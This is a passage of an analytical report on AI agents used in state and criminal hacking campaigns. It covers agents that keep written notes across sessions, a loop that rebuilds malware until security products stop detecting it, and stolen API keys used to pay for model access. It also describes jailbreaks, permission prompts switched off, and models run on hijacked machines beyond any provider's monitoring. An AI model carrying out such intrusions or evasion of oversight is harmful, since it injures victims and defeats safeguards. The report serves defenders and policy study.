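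The National Cyber Security Centre warned that future frameworks may emphasize stealth more. Operators can achieve some of this without better AI by telling agents to wait between attempts and leave most machines alone. They would lose some of the advantage in speed, but having an agent wait for weeks costs less than having a person do it. Any groups that already work this way are less likely to appear in reports by Microsoft or CrowdStrike, so the known campaigns probably make agents look easier to detect than they have to be.

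## How do agents keep an operation going for weeks or months?

A group may need only three hours to steal a database, but a government that wants to read a ministry's mail throughout a year of negotiations has to keep its operation going all year. People call such operations "sustained", but the word can mean that an agent works for hours without help, that an operation resumes where it left off after stopping, or that the group's access survives the defenders' attempts to remove it.

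An operation can have one of these qualities without the others. An agent in the fisheries ministry could search the mail server all night without help, then lose its access in the morning when somebody resets a password. A forgotten back door could stay open for a year with no agent using it. There is good evidence that agents work for hours unaided and that operations resume from written records, but much less evidence that agents can keep their access when defenders are trying to remove them.

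### Working without help

Anthropic's September 2026 report described agent frameworks that did reconnaissance, broke into networks and stole data from several victims in parallel for "hours or days at a time", with little human input. The three examples it gave were criminals or hacktivists (people who hack for a political cause), not state groups. One of them, a Russian-speaking criminal, ran a campaign that attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days, reusing a method that had worked and adapting it slightly to each target.

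As with GTG-1002, ordinary software may have kept the four-day run going by starting a new agent whenever the last one finished and giving it the next job on a list. Anthropic doesn't give the length of the longest single session, so the run doesn't show that one agent followed a plan for four days.

### Written memory

A language model remembers nothing from one session to the next, so an operation that lasts longer than a session needs written records. GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group in the same report, saved its target lists, stolen credentials, the state of each attack and its standing instructions. In the fisheries case, an agent might end Monday's session by noting that the maintenance account's password opens the file server and that it has searched half the mailboxes. The target list might name the transport ministry as next, and a standing instruction from a person might put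 the minister's laptop off limits. On Thursday, an agent in a new session could read these notes and go straight to the other half of the mailboxes.

GTG-1002's framework kept similar records. Anthropic also found the method in some influence operations, where people reused files of political instructions almost word for word across hundreds of sessions.

Notes can be out of date or wrong. If the ministry changed the password on Tuesday, the agent will find out on Thursday, when the login fails. A false entry is worse when nobody tests it, because if Monday's agent wrongly records that the mail server has no useful flaws, every later session may skip it. GTG-10007's operators seem to have anticipated this, since they told the agents looking for software flaws to require evidence for their findings. Anthropic doesn't say how well this worked.

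Standing instructions also make it harder to judge how independent an agent is. A person can write an instruction once and have agents apply it for weeks. An investigator who counted messages from people during those weeks would find almost none, even though the agents were following a person's directions throughout.

### GTG-10007: research that continued while its owners were away

GTG-10007 targeted about 50 organisations, including government agencies in several countries and companies in fields such as education, energy and finance. It took hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education-technology company. It also got into a retail company's live systems and showed that it could change them. From a Southeast Asian government agency, it took citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses.

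The operators ran several lines of work in parallel, using shared tools and infrastructure. They broke into organisations, did reconnaissance on foreign governments, searched security products for unknown flaws, developed malware and built a system for collecting intelligence. A lead agent often divided the reconnaissance and the work inside networks among many subagents.

According to Anthropic, the agents kept searching for flaws and collecting intelligence while the operators were away. They looked for flaws mainly in security software and network appliances, the devices that connect an organisation's network to the internet or protect it. An agent examined a product's code, worked out where it might be vulnerable, wrote an exploit and tested it on a copy of the product in the group's own lab. If the exploit failed, the agent revised it and tried again. Working exploits went into the group's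 private collection.

One of these workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group used its lab to confirm several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of the possible zero-days turned out to be real.

This kind of research suits an unattended agent. The lab copy shows clearly whether each attempt worked, and a failed attempt has almost no consequences because there is no victim to alert. An agent inside a ministry's network has neither advantage, so a month of unattended research is weak evidence that an agent could spend a month unattended in somebody's network. The research can still supply new ways of getting in, and GTG-10007 did try to exploit the same kinds of appliances at several government organisations.

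The reconnaissance also ran continuously. People chose the kinds of organisations to look at, and the agents searched for their internet-facing systems and checked these against known flaws. Each round's findings went into the shared records and added targets to the next round. The list could grow without a person adding each target, which moved the agents a small step from tactical work towards deciding whom to attack.

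The collection system's 13 agents ran on a schedule and downloaded material from social media and websites, including public US military and government pages such as contract postings. Another program summarised and scored the material in the style of an intelligence report, and the summaries went to an online portal. This is the clearest case of agents working over a long period with nobody involved, but it was also the easiest job. The websites were public, so the agents had no secret access to protect, and an agent that failed one day could try again the next.

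People developed the workflows, read their output and took part in the break-ins. Anthropic says this hands-on work targeted only victims in China. That is hard to reconcile with the records from the Southeast Asian agency, unless an automated workflow retrieved them without an operator working in the agency's systems. That would be more impressive than the 13 collection agents, but Anthropic doesn't explain how the group got the records.

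### Was GTG-10007 working for a state?

Anthropic calls GTG-10007 an espionage operation but doesn't name a government behind it. The operators probably lived in Changsha, in China's Hunan province. Two were undergraduates at a school of computer and communication engineering. One had interned at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin.

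CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* attributes the exploit research to two undergraduates. Anthropic wrote that two *of* the operators were students, which implies there were others.

The best evidence of a state link is what the group collected. Military doctrine and regional defence reporting would interest an intelligence service, and Anthropic says the collection matched state priorities. The portal also suggests that people read the summaries. But a government spying on foreigners has little use for the personal data of students at a Chinese company, and the group did its hands-on hacking in China.

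The operators may have worked for a state contractor. They may also have been collecting exploits to sell or to impress an employer. The published evidence doesn't settle this, so GTG-10007 is best treated as a *possible* state operation.

### GTG-20006: Russian espionage with automated workflows

The evidence of a state link is stronger for GTG-20006. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, also known as APT29 or Cozy Bear. Western intelligence agencies attribute Midnight Blizzard to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*). Midnight Blizzard is separate from Forest Blizzard, the military intelligence group whose malware queried a language model in Ukraine. The Russian embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to a request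 for comment (Internazionale, 2026, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*).

One of the operators spoke Russian and called himself "JackPoterz". Anthropic found more than 20 organisations in the group's plans, reconnaissance and live operations, so the group may not have broken into all of them. The figure also seems to leave out some organisations the group scanned, since Anthropic says the group scanned systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations alone.

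Most targets were in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and the group was especially interested in military drones. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. It also stole the development software for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built, who supplied the parts and what the company planned to release next. In North Africa, it took over the central account server of a government technology authority and stole more than 300,000 national identity records.

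The group broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected traffic to its own servers, which tried to infect guests' devices. The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine* reports that Microsoft, which had investigated the hotel attacks separately, said AI had helped with a significant portion of the group's operations. This gives Anthropic's account some outside support, though "significant" is vague.

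Agents did much of the routine work. They researched and registered internet domains, set up the servers for phishing emails, sent the emails and watched for victims who fell for them. AI also extracted and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. In the phishing work, people mainly stepped in to improve the "skills", written instructions that Claude Code loads for particular kinds of tasks.

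People supervised the intrusions much more closely than the phishing. Claude ran commands on victims' systems, stole credentials and moved through networks under an operator's direction, and Anthropic says a person made each targeting decision.

The group also automated some of the work of keeping its access. AI helped it register its own devices with victims' cloud services, so that those services would treat the devices as the victims' own. Scheduled jobs, which ran without human involvement, renewed stolen access tokens and kept copying files from victims' cloud storage. An access token lets a program use an account without entering the password each time. A simple script can renew one, so the renewals are little evidence of what a model can do.

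### Rebuilding malware until nothing detects it

GTG-20006's most unusual workflow dealt with its malware. Espionage groups have long built their own tools and used them until defenders learned to recognise them, at which point a programmer had to change the tools or write new ones. GTG-20006 handed this job to agents:

1. Agents monitored whether security products had begun to detect the group's malware.
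2. When a product did, agents identified what it had recognised, changed those parts and rebuilt the malware.
3. They repeated this until the products no longer detected it.
4. The new version went onto disposable servers, ready for the group's next attacks.

The text of Anthropic's report doesn't give the number of versions or how long the loop ran, though a figure of 130 days has circulated second-hand.

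Like GTG-10007's exploit research, this loop could run unattended because it had an automatic test. The test checked whether a product flagged the file, and if one did, the agents could try again without understanding the operation's aims.

As an invented example, suppose an analyst needs one day to write a signature, a rule that recognises a particular malicious file, and the attackers' programmer needs ten days to rebuild the malware. The analyst's day of work puts the malware out of use for ten days. If agents can rebuild it in two hours, the same work gains the defenders only two hours. Anthropic says that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders" in this way. It adds that, "at least in theory", capable attackers can now get past traditional detections faster than defenders can deploy them.

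That caution is justified, because security software looks not only for known signatures but also for suspicious behaviour, such as a program reading stored passwords. An agent can rewrite a file in many ways, but the malware still has to do roughly the same things on the victim's machine. "Undetected" also means only undetected by the products the group could check.

The security firm ReversingLabs has some independent evidence. In 25 days it received five builds of the group's stager, a small program that fetches the rest of the malware. Each build had a different digital fingerprint, but there were only two variants of the code, so some builds differed only slightly. The firm says this fits the loop Anthropic described but cannot show whether AI produced the builds. A human programmer could easily make five in 25 days. The group may have made more, because the firm counted only the builds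 it received, and it probably wouldn't have received one that nobody noticed.

ReversingLabs also says it had identified and classified the malware weeks before Anthropic published its report. If so, the rebuilding didn't hide the malware from everyone. The firm credits its analysis of the malware's behaviour, a kind of analysis it sells.

A new version of the malware is also useless until it gets onto a machine. If the ministry has removed the old version and closed the hole that let it in, the attackers must trick somebody again or find another route. The loop therefore kept the group's tools usable but did not by itself preserve its access to a particular victim.

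Anthropic says that when security products flagged the group's malware inside victims' networks, the group used Claude to modify and redeploy it. That comes closer to keeping access after defenders respond. But Anthropic doesn't say how often this worked, or whether the victims' security teams were trying to remove the group at the time. Some of the malware also blocked security updates on the victim's machine so that it wouldn't get new detection signatures. Blocking updates doesn't require an AI agent, and it may have protected the malware as effectively as modifying it did.

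### Two quiet weeks at a school

A long operation may consist mostly of waiting, as in one intrusion that Kaspersky reconstructed from the campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America. The attacks took place in September and October 2026, according to the Turkish news report *Kaspersky, eğitim kurumlarına yönelik yapay zeka ajanlı saldırıları ortaya çıkardı*.

The attackers used CyberStrikeAI, an open-source penetration testing framework that combines a language model with a server for controlling compromised machines. Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* reports that the framework first appeared on GitHub in November 2025 and identifies 21 internet addresses running it in January and February 2026.

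The attackers first got in by hand, without the framework, through a compromised database server. They spent about a day gathering information and preparing their tools, then did nothing visible for two weeks. Then they installed the program the agent would work through. The agent mapped the network in one burst and moved through it in another a few days later.

The attackers took about 18 days to get from the first day of manual work to the administrators' accounts. The bursts of agent activity that Help Net Security describes add up to about six hours of that. For most of the remaining time, the attackers kept their access because nobody had noticed the compromised server or shut them out of it, so AI seems to have played no part in the longest phase of the intrusion.

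The published accounts don't explain the pause. The attackers may have been waiting to see whether anyone had noticed them, or busy with other victims. One team could have broken in and passed its access to another. CNews' *«Лаборатория Касперского» представила первый подробный технический анализ реальной атаки на организации* (2026) reports that Kaspersky couldn't confirm that a single operator controlled all the infrastructure it found.

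Whatever the reason, somebody had to decide to end the pause and install the agent's program. In CyberStrikeAI, a person sets the tasks and the model chooses the tools and commands, so the several days between the agent's two main bursts of work may also have been spent waiting for a person. The attackers' control server mostly restarted during business hours in China's time zone, which suggests that people were looking after it. Kaspersky expects the operator's job to shift from setting tasks to monitoring the model, which would probably shorten some of these gaps.

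The scripts contained comments in Chinese, and the framework comes from China's security community. But anyone can download the framework, and Kaspersky didn't link the attacks to a known group, so there is no good evidence that a state ran the operation. The case is still useful because it shows human and agent phases alternating.

Kaspersky's products detected signs of the intrusion, including credential theft and traffic to the framework's server. The published accounts don't say whether anyone at the school or university acted on the alerts. If nobody did, the agent never faced an active defender.

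### Keeping access when defenders fight back

To keep access for months, an agent would have to notice when it was losing it and work out why. A password in the fisheries ministry might stop working because someone had found the intruder, or because staff change their passwords every 90 days. The agent should probably stay quiet for a while if it has been found, but it can look for the new password if the change was routine. Trying every spare login at once would be a mistake if the defenders were watching, because it would reveal all the group's other ways in.

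No campaign described so far shows agents handling such a problem alone for months against active defenders. The campaign in Vietnam lasted about nine months, but people ran it with Claude's advice. The longest unattended runs Anthropic reports *inside* victims' systems lasted hours or days, apart from scheduled jobs such as renewing tokens.

Attackers can prepare for some defensive measures. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who used Claude against European political organisations and tampered with one victim's backups, presumably so that restoring them would bring the infection back. Criminals in another case created new credentials so that they would keep their access even if defenders reset the stolen ones. Such preparations can work without a clever agent at hand when defenders respond. But if the defenders find them, they fail, and someone has to come up with another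 plan.

The lack of a public case could be partly because quiet intruders are harder to catch. A developer that discovers its model being used in a campaign will also close the accounts, possibly before anyone can see how long the agents would have lasted.

A patient group could schedule an agent to run once a week, read its notes, check that a single login still works, and stop. This would use little computing and leave few traces. Attackers already use schedules, written records and backup ways into a network. To show that agents had kept access to a network without human help, an investigator would need the victim's records of its attempts to remove them and the attackers' logs showing that no person stepped in.

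## What happens when a campaign loses access to its AI model?

Suppose the agent in the fisheries ministry is halfway through the minister's mailbox when the model's developer closes the group's account. The agent's next request returns an error, and the search stops. The extra account on the mail server and the stolen passwords still work, so the group still has access to the ministry. Somebody can continue the search by hand, or connect the framework to another company's model and have it read the notes. The group loses some time and may have to use a worse model.

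An AI agent gets every decision from a model. If the model runs on someone else's computers, the host can read the agent's requests and stop answering them. Hackers who work by hand also rely on servers and internet addresses that other companies can take away, but they make their own decisions. Hacking groups have tried to get around the host's control by using models that rarely refuse, stealing other customers' access and running models on hijacked machines.

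### What account bans achieved

An agent's requests give the company hosting its model something close to a running log of the intrusion. Google disrupted an Iranian group's campaign using what the group revealed when it asked for help with a script, and an agent may send thousands of such requests.

Anthropic says it disrupted the activity in every case in its September 2026 report. As with GTG-1002, that couldn't remove intruders from victims' networks, so a ban does the most good before there are any victims. Help Net Security reports that Google caught a Chinese espionage group using Gemini to design an automated penetration testing framework, and disabled the group's assets while the framework was still being built. Two months later, Google had evidence that a China-linked group was building its own attack framework, probably for espionage. The coverage doesn't say whether this was the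 same group.

AI providers are sometimes slow to ban attackers. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes several criminal operations that relied on Claude Code in campaigns lasting weeks.

We know very little about what groups do after a ban. A developer can recognise a returning group only if the new account resembles the old one, and it can't see the group at all on a rival's service. Switching services is easy. Another Chinese espionage group used a program called CC Switch, which let it send its requests to Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's Codex. A ban by one company may be only a nuisance to a group with that arrangement. CJ Moses describes a similar case on Amazon's security blog, in which a Russian-speaking criminal used several commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries.

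AI developers share information about these groups partly to stop a group banned by one company from switching to another's model, but this helps only if the other company acts on the information.

### Models that rarely refuse

Most attackers seen using ARTEX seem to have chosen models that did little to restrict them. In an alert on 13 November 2026, the FBI said that Chinese models were the most common on ARTEX servers controlled by attackers, and that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. According to the FBI, as quoted in The Vanguard USA, these models are capable, fairly cheap and show a "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing".

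According to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, the alert summarises 11 earlier reports and describes no new incidents. It therefore isn't entirely independent evidence. Investigators also rarely see the servers of more careful groups, which may use other models.

An earlier test supports the point about guardrails. NIST (2025) found that DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, which is wording designed to get around a model's refusals. The American models tested complied with 8 percent. The test predates the models the FBI named, so the exact figures may not apply to them.

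Even if its model rarely refuses requests, DeepSeek could still watch the traffic on its own servers and close attackers' accounts. The passages quoted from the alert don't say whether it does. But closing accounts would achieve less than it does for Anthropic, because DeepSeek publishes its models. It released previews of V4 Flash and V4 Pro as open source in April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Unveils Flagship AI Model a Year After Breakthrough* (2026). A group banned by DeepSeek could rent the same model from another hosting company or run it on its own hardware.

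A government can afford that hardware, so a state group's simplest way to stop depending on a host is probably to run an open-weight model itself. Doing so used to mean accepting a much weaker model. *First Take*, a note by the consultancy Gartner, rates V4 Flash close to the best models at using tools and writing code, at roughly a tenth of the cost. If that is right, a group that loses access to Claude now loses less capability than it would have in September 2025.

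### Stolen access

Groups that want the best commercial models can use somebody else's account. A program normally connects to a provider's models with an API key, a string of characters that works like a password and identifies the account to bill. Anyone who copies the key can use the models at the owner's expense. Security firms call this LLMjacking.

Programmers sometimes accidentally publish keys with their code. Thieves also break into AI gateways, programs that pass requests from a company's applications to model providers. A gateway may hold keys for several providers, so one break-in can give thieves access to several of them. Microsoft (2026) describes attackers stealing secrets from a gateway built with LiteLLM, a widely used gateway program.

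A stolen key saves attackers money. Google considers the cost of the best models and of powerful computers one of the main barriers to attackers' use of AI. It also found that the average black-market price of AI accounts had more than doubled in 2026, according to ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度*.

A stolen key also hides who is using the model. If the fisheries group used a bank's key, its requests would appear to come from the bank, mixed with the bank's ordinary traffic, and the provider couldn't close the account without cutting off a paying customer. But the provider could still read the requests, and a question about how to get into a ministry's mail server would look odd coming from a bank.

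Most of the known thieves are criminals, and many resell what they steal. Google calls the resale services "LLM Mixers". One of them, Jet Night, sells unlimited use for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026). Google doubts that Jet Night could make a profit at that price without stolen keys. A state group could buy access from such a service instead of stealing it, but the service would be one more host that could read the group's requests.

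### How long a stolen key lasts

The costs on record are high. In the thefts that Google's Mandiant investigated in 2026, some victims ran up more than $100,000 in charges in a single day, and some totals reached $1 million before the victims cut off the access. (The line beneath the headline of TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* says $100,000 "in minutes", but Google's figure is for a day.)

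Other thieves ran up bills much faster than $100,000 a day. One of Jet Night's suppliers made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million, or roughly $2 a call. In another case, a botnet (a network of hijacked machines) made millions of calls in about 24 hours before the owner revoked the credentials. According to Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, CrowdStrike saw almost 200,000 requests in two minutes before the service's rate limits slowed them. Many of those requests seemed to come from the thief's own customers.

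Access used this heavily probably lasts hours or days, because someone soon notices the bill or the traffic. Jet Night has announced several outages, which Google thinks happened when victims discovered that their keys had been stolen and revoked them.

An attacker who uses a key for break-ins needs much less. The planning agents in one Vapor Panda intrusion took in about 1.4 billion tokens, which would cost between $140 and $35,000 at the prices LLM Mixers charge ($0.10 to $25 per million tokens). Even $35,000 is far less than $1 million in eight hours, and a large company could easily overlook $140 in its monthly bill.

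In one case that fits this reasoning, Anthropic found that criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters had stolen AI keys during several break-ins. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Mandiant's cases may therefore understate how long stolen access can last, since companies are more likely to call in investigators over a huge bill than a small one. A patient espionage group could perhaps use a key until its owner replaced it as a matter of routine, though nobody has published a case of a state group doing so.

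### Models on hijacked machines

A group can avoid AI companies by running an open-weight model on a machine it has broken into. Google reported in September 2026 that UNC6508, a group linked to China, had done this during a large intrusion campaign against US medical facilities. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, the group hosted the model itself in compromised cloud environments.

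The public description includes little else. It omits which model the group ran, what the model did and whose cloud environments these were. The case is good evidence that a state-linked group has run its own model at a victim's expense, but we can't tell whether the model ran any part of the intrusions or only sorted documents.

With this arrangement, no AI developer receives the requests or checks them for misuse, and nobody can revoke a key. The account's owner doesn't know they are hosting the model, but they may notice the cost, because large models need powerful graphics processors (GPUs), which are expensive to rent.

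Mandiant investigated a more fully described case, which Google hasn't linked to a state. The intruder got into a company's Google Cloud account with an access token that a programmer had accidentally exposed. They then switched on Google's own hosted models, requested a larger allowance of GPUs and started several big machines, all at the company's expense. They also created a new account with its own key so they could get back in later.

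Such a setup can survive the defenders' usual first response. eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* notes that resetting a stolen password doesn't remove servers or scheduled jobs the intruder has already created. The owner of a stolen key can disable it immediately by revoking it, but a hijacked machine keeps running until somebody finds it and shuts it down.

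### The operation that stole its own model access

In November 2026, Amazon described a campaign that paid for its AI model use with stolen API keys, and called it "a self-sustaining operation". ARTEX agents looked for AI applications exposed to the internet, such as gateways and programs for building chatbots. They extracted API keys, tested them and put the working ones into a shared pool. The agents then used the pooled keys to run their own models while they looked for more.

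Amazon learned about it from MadPot, its network of decoy servers. Moses writes that between 3 October and 5 November the decoys captured requests from ARTEX agents that included their "operating memory", the records they kept of their campaigns. These dates cover only the period when Amazon was receiving the requests, so the campaign may have started earlier or continued afterwards, though Cybernews treats them as its beginning and end.

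The decoys imitated services that give access to language models. The agents most likely mistook a decoy for a real service, added it to their pool, and sent it some of their own requests. If so, Amazon was briefly the campaign's host and could read whatever the agents sent it. This is a risk of using stolen access, since the thieves don't know who runs the service.

People started the operation by setting up ARTEX and giving the agents their aim. They must also have supplied the first model access, because an agent can't look for a key without a model. They told the agents to work through a fixed sequence of countries, to prefer companies' live systems to personal projects, and to grade each stolen credential by whether it worked and what it could reach. Other instructions in the captured records ruled out government domains and targets in mainland China, and required the agents to send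 all their traffic through proxies, which hide where it comes from.

Amazon had "moderate confidence" that several separate groups linked to China were behind the ARTEX campaigns it saw. It based this on prompts in Simplified Chinese, time-zone settings, the choice of targets and the tools. That doesn't mean a state ordered the campaigns. Spies would have little reason to rule out government domains, and Amazon's title calls the campaigns "cybercrime".

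The captured records contain the same kind of self-reporting that has proved unreliable in other cases. They name hundreds of targets, but Amazon warned that the agents may not have breached all of them. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* adds that Amazon couldn't independently verify every result.

Even so, this is the closest any reported agent operation has come to supplying its own computing. Some thieves resell stolen access, and the ShinyHunters affiliates used a stolen key for other attacks. In Amazon's case, the agents followed people's instructions to obtain keys for the model use they needed to keep working. The keys covered only that use. ARTEX also needs a server, and the coverage doesn't say who paid for that or for the proxies.

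In the second quarter of 2026, an attacker in another criminal campaign broke into an organisation's cloud account and ran several agents there, which harvested thousands of credentials from other organisations in under six hours. The agents ran on the victim's machines, but the published accounts don't mention the attacker using the stolen credentials to pay for the model. Nothing technical seems to prevent a group from both running agents on a victim's machines and paying for the model with stolen credentials.

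Whether such an operation can sustain itself depends on how much model use it takes to find a working key and how much that key provides before its owner revokes it. With invented numbers, if finding a key takes $40 of model use and the average key provides $200, each key provides enough to find five more, and the pool grows. If owners revoke their keys sooner, so that the average key provides only $30, the pool shrinks until the operation stops or a person pays for more model use. The coverage of Amazon's findings includes neither figure, so "self-sustaining" describes how the operation was organised better than it describes anything Amazon is known to have measured.

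Competition among attackers could also make keys harder to find. Amazon's decoys recorded about 680,000 attempts to exploit known flaws in AI tools in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.2 million in the third, according to Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS*. Half of the newly installed AI decoys were first attacked within 107 minutes. Several thieves may use the same exposed key at once, which would run up the bill faster and probably get the key revoked sooner.

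## Where were humans still necessary?

In all the state campaigns described so far, people chose the targets or at least the kind of target, and they often gave instructions while the agents worked. This doesn't show that the agents needed them. People may have been involved because the agent couldn't do a task, because they wanted to keep a decision the agent could have made, or because they had something the agent lacked, such as old stolen files, accounts, money or knowledge of what the government wanted.

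An operator might take over from the agent at the fisheries minister's mailbox for reasons of ability, choice or resources. The reason is ability if the agent has tried to open the mailbox and failed. It is choice if the operator wants his superior's permission before anyone reads a minister's mail, and resources if he has the minister's password from an intrusion three years ago.

A better model might not need human help with tasks that earlier models couldn't do, but it would still lack any password it hadn't encountered. Where the operator involved humans by choice, the operator could stop doing so at any time.

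Attackers rarely write down why they stepped in, so we mostly infer the reason by comparing campaigns. If agents in another campaign did the same job unaided, the agents' inability isn't a good explanation. The reasons can also overlap, since an operator may keep a decision for himself because he has seen agents make it badly.

### Setting aims and targets

The controller that ran Vapor Panda's agents held files of targets, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). The group got deepest into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries and also compromised an interior ministry in the Middle East, all ordinary targets for spies. CrowdStrike suspected that the group used ARTEX to gain more access in less time rather than to carry out a new mission, the German site KIberblick reports. If so, the same people as before probably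 set the group's aims.

Language models can help choose targets. Information Age reports that in August 2026, attackers used them to test known flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers, and to compile a list of organisations to attack. The campaign hit hundreds of organisations.

But such a list only shows who has a particular flaw. A government usually starts by asking who knows the smallest acceptable quota, and then looks for any way in. An agent could probably work out that the fisheries ministry sets the quota, but someone would have to tell it that the government now cares more about fish than about gas.

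A person has to set the aim, but perhaps only once. People chose the kinds of organisation that GTG-10007 would target, and its agents then added targets of those kinds to their own list. GTG-20006 used AI to gather public information and build target lists for its phishing. Since AI can do some of this work, operators who still pick every target themselves, as GTG-1002's did, may be doing so by choice.

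An attacker can also keep the same goal while changing methods. GTG-50020, Anthropic's name for the Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies, wanted access to an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic says he tried more than a dozen ways to get it, and all of them failed.

### Building and repairing the framework

GTG-1002 needed programmers to build its framework. By the summer of 2026, a group could download a framework or have a model write much of it. In the criminal campaign that harvested thousands of credentials from a hijacked cloud account, the attacker used a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions to plan, build and run everything in under six hours, according to Help Net Security. The agents fixed errors as they worked.

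Collecting exposed passwords in bulk is simpler than working through a ministry's network, so this doesn't show that a chatbot could have built GTG-1002's framework in an afternoon. The Chinese espionage group that asked Gemini to design a framework wanted one that could handle unpredictable environments, and the group was still trying to build it when Google intervened.

People also had to improve the frameworks they already had. GTG-20006's operator intervened in the automated phishing work mainly to revise the written skills that guided it. The same group's agents could rebuild malware without such help, probably because it is easy to tell whether a security product detects the malware, but much harder to tell why a phishing email failed. If nobody at the fisheries ministry opens an attachment, the wording may be wrong, the sender may look suspicious, or a filter may have blocked the email.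 A person who knows what officials there normally receive has a better chance of guessing the reason.

Anthropic doesn't say what the operator changed, so the reason could be ability, resources or both. His edits may have mattered more than an approval would have, because every later run followed the revised instructions.

GTG-10007's operators also spent much of their time on development and on using what their workflows produced. In the attacks on South Korean banks, which CrowdStrike attributed to a lone criminal, the attacker's server held a document in Chinese that specified how the model should carry out its tests. Infosecurity Magazine doesn't say who wrote the document, and the attacker could have had a model draft it.

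### Supplying access and data

The clearest case of a person supplying what the agents lacked is Vapor Panda's attack on the Greek government body. The operator gave the agent the 2022 copy of the mail server's directory, with the keys that let it pass as an administrator. He also gave it the VPN key, which he said came from an email leak in May 2024, according to CrowdStrike's account in Help Net Security. The agent found the VPN settings itself, in a user's sent mail.

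The operator supplied files, and the agent did the technical work. Without those files, even a more capable model would have had to find another way in.

Still, the operator may not have had to hand them over himself. If he searched the group's archive for a VPN key after the agent had found the settings, an agent with access to the archive could have done the same. The group may not have wanted to give a model on somebody else's computers access to the whole archive. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* mentions that Vapor Panda may have run its own models, which would remove that worry.

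Agents can also find stolen or exposed secrets on their own if those secrets are public. In Microsoft's five-minute example, an agent found what it needed in public code on GitHub. A person's advantage is therefore having private material, and established state groups have more of it than newcomers do.

It is harder to say why the attackers in Kaspersky's case broke into the school or university by hand before they installed the agent. They may have doubted that the agent could get in, or they may already have had access to the database server when they decided to use one. Kaspersky's findings fit both explanations.

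### Directing the agents and approving their next steps

The best evidence of what operators told their agents in 2026 comes from CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the agents' work because the controller intermittently exposed its records to the internet. Bot Mutiny notes that CrowdStrike cites no government or victim that has confirmed its findings. The transcripts also show only what the operator typed into ARTEX, so they would not include anything he did elsewhere.

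His entries were in Chinese and carried the label "human instruction". The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that they told the agents to:

- write web shells, which are small programs that let an attacker control a web server from outside;
- extract the passwords of domain administrators, who control the Windows machines across a network;
- list which machines had security software on them;
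- in one case, find Windows machines without CrowdStrike's own product.

GTG-1002's operators mostly approved or rejected what Claude proposed, but these entries are orders for the next piece of work. The agents were able to carry out such orders, so the remaining question is whether they would have done the same work unprompted.

Agents probably would sometimes have sought administrator access without being told to. At a pharmaceutical company, an agent combined two flaws to reach the cloud systems, then worked its way up to an administrator's account. Help Net Security doesn't mention any instruction to do so. An operator who tells agents to get administrators' passwords may just be setting priorities or being impatient.

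The orders about security software are better evidence of a gap in the agents' ability. ARTEX doesn't try to hide by default, so without the orders its agents might not have avoided the best-protected machines. The operator knew to avoid them, and perhaps also knew which security product to worry about most.

The operator can't have approved every action. The agents sent requests as often as every ten seconds, and at the highest rate CrowdStrike reported, over 1,500 commands an hour, he would have had less than two and a half seconds to read each one. He could direct the work and step in at important points, but he had to leave most of the steps to the agents.

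Some operators gave up approvals altogether. In July 2026, whoever attacked Thailand's finance ministry ran an agent in a mode that skips the usual permission requests before dangerous commands. Hunt.io's *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* describes logs in which the agent listed the ministry's machines and went through files. Hunt.io couldn't tell from the files it reviewed how the attackers first got in, so a person may have done that part. But the case shows that human approval can be a setting that the operator can switch off.

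Approval is also a weaker check when the operator doesn't understand what he is approving. In a November alert quoted by The Vanguard USA, the FBI said ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets. According to Anthropic, the criminals it linked to ShinyHunters gave the AI a general goal, such as using a stolen credential, and often didn't understand the network it was working in. Such operators can still decide whether to take a risk, but they can't judge whether the AI's plan is any good.

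### Why GTG-10007 did its hands-on work at home

GTG-10007's operators joined in once either an automated workflow or weak or stolen passwords had given them access to a network. An AI assistant then helped them explore the network, gather more credentials and move to the next machine. The automated workflows also targeted foreign governments, but Anthropic says the operators did this hands-on work only against victims inside China.

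It gives no reason. The automated attacks abroad may have opened few ways in, leaving the operators little to do there. They may have thought hands-on work against a foreign government was too risky, although breaking into Chinese companies from Changsha also risks arrest. Or they may have found Chinese systems easier because they could read the language.

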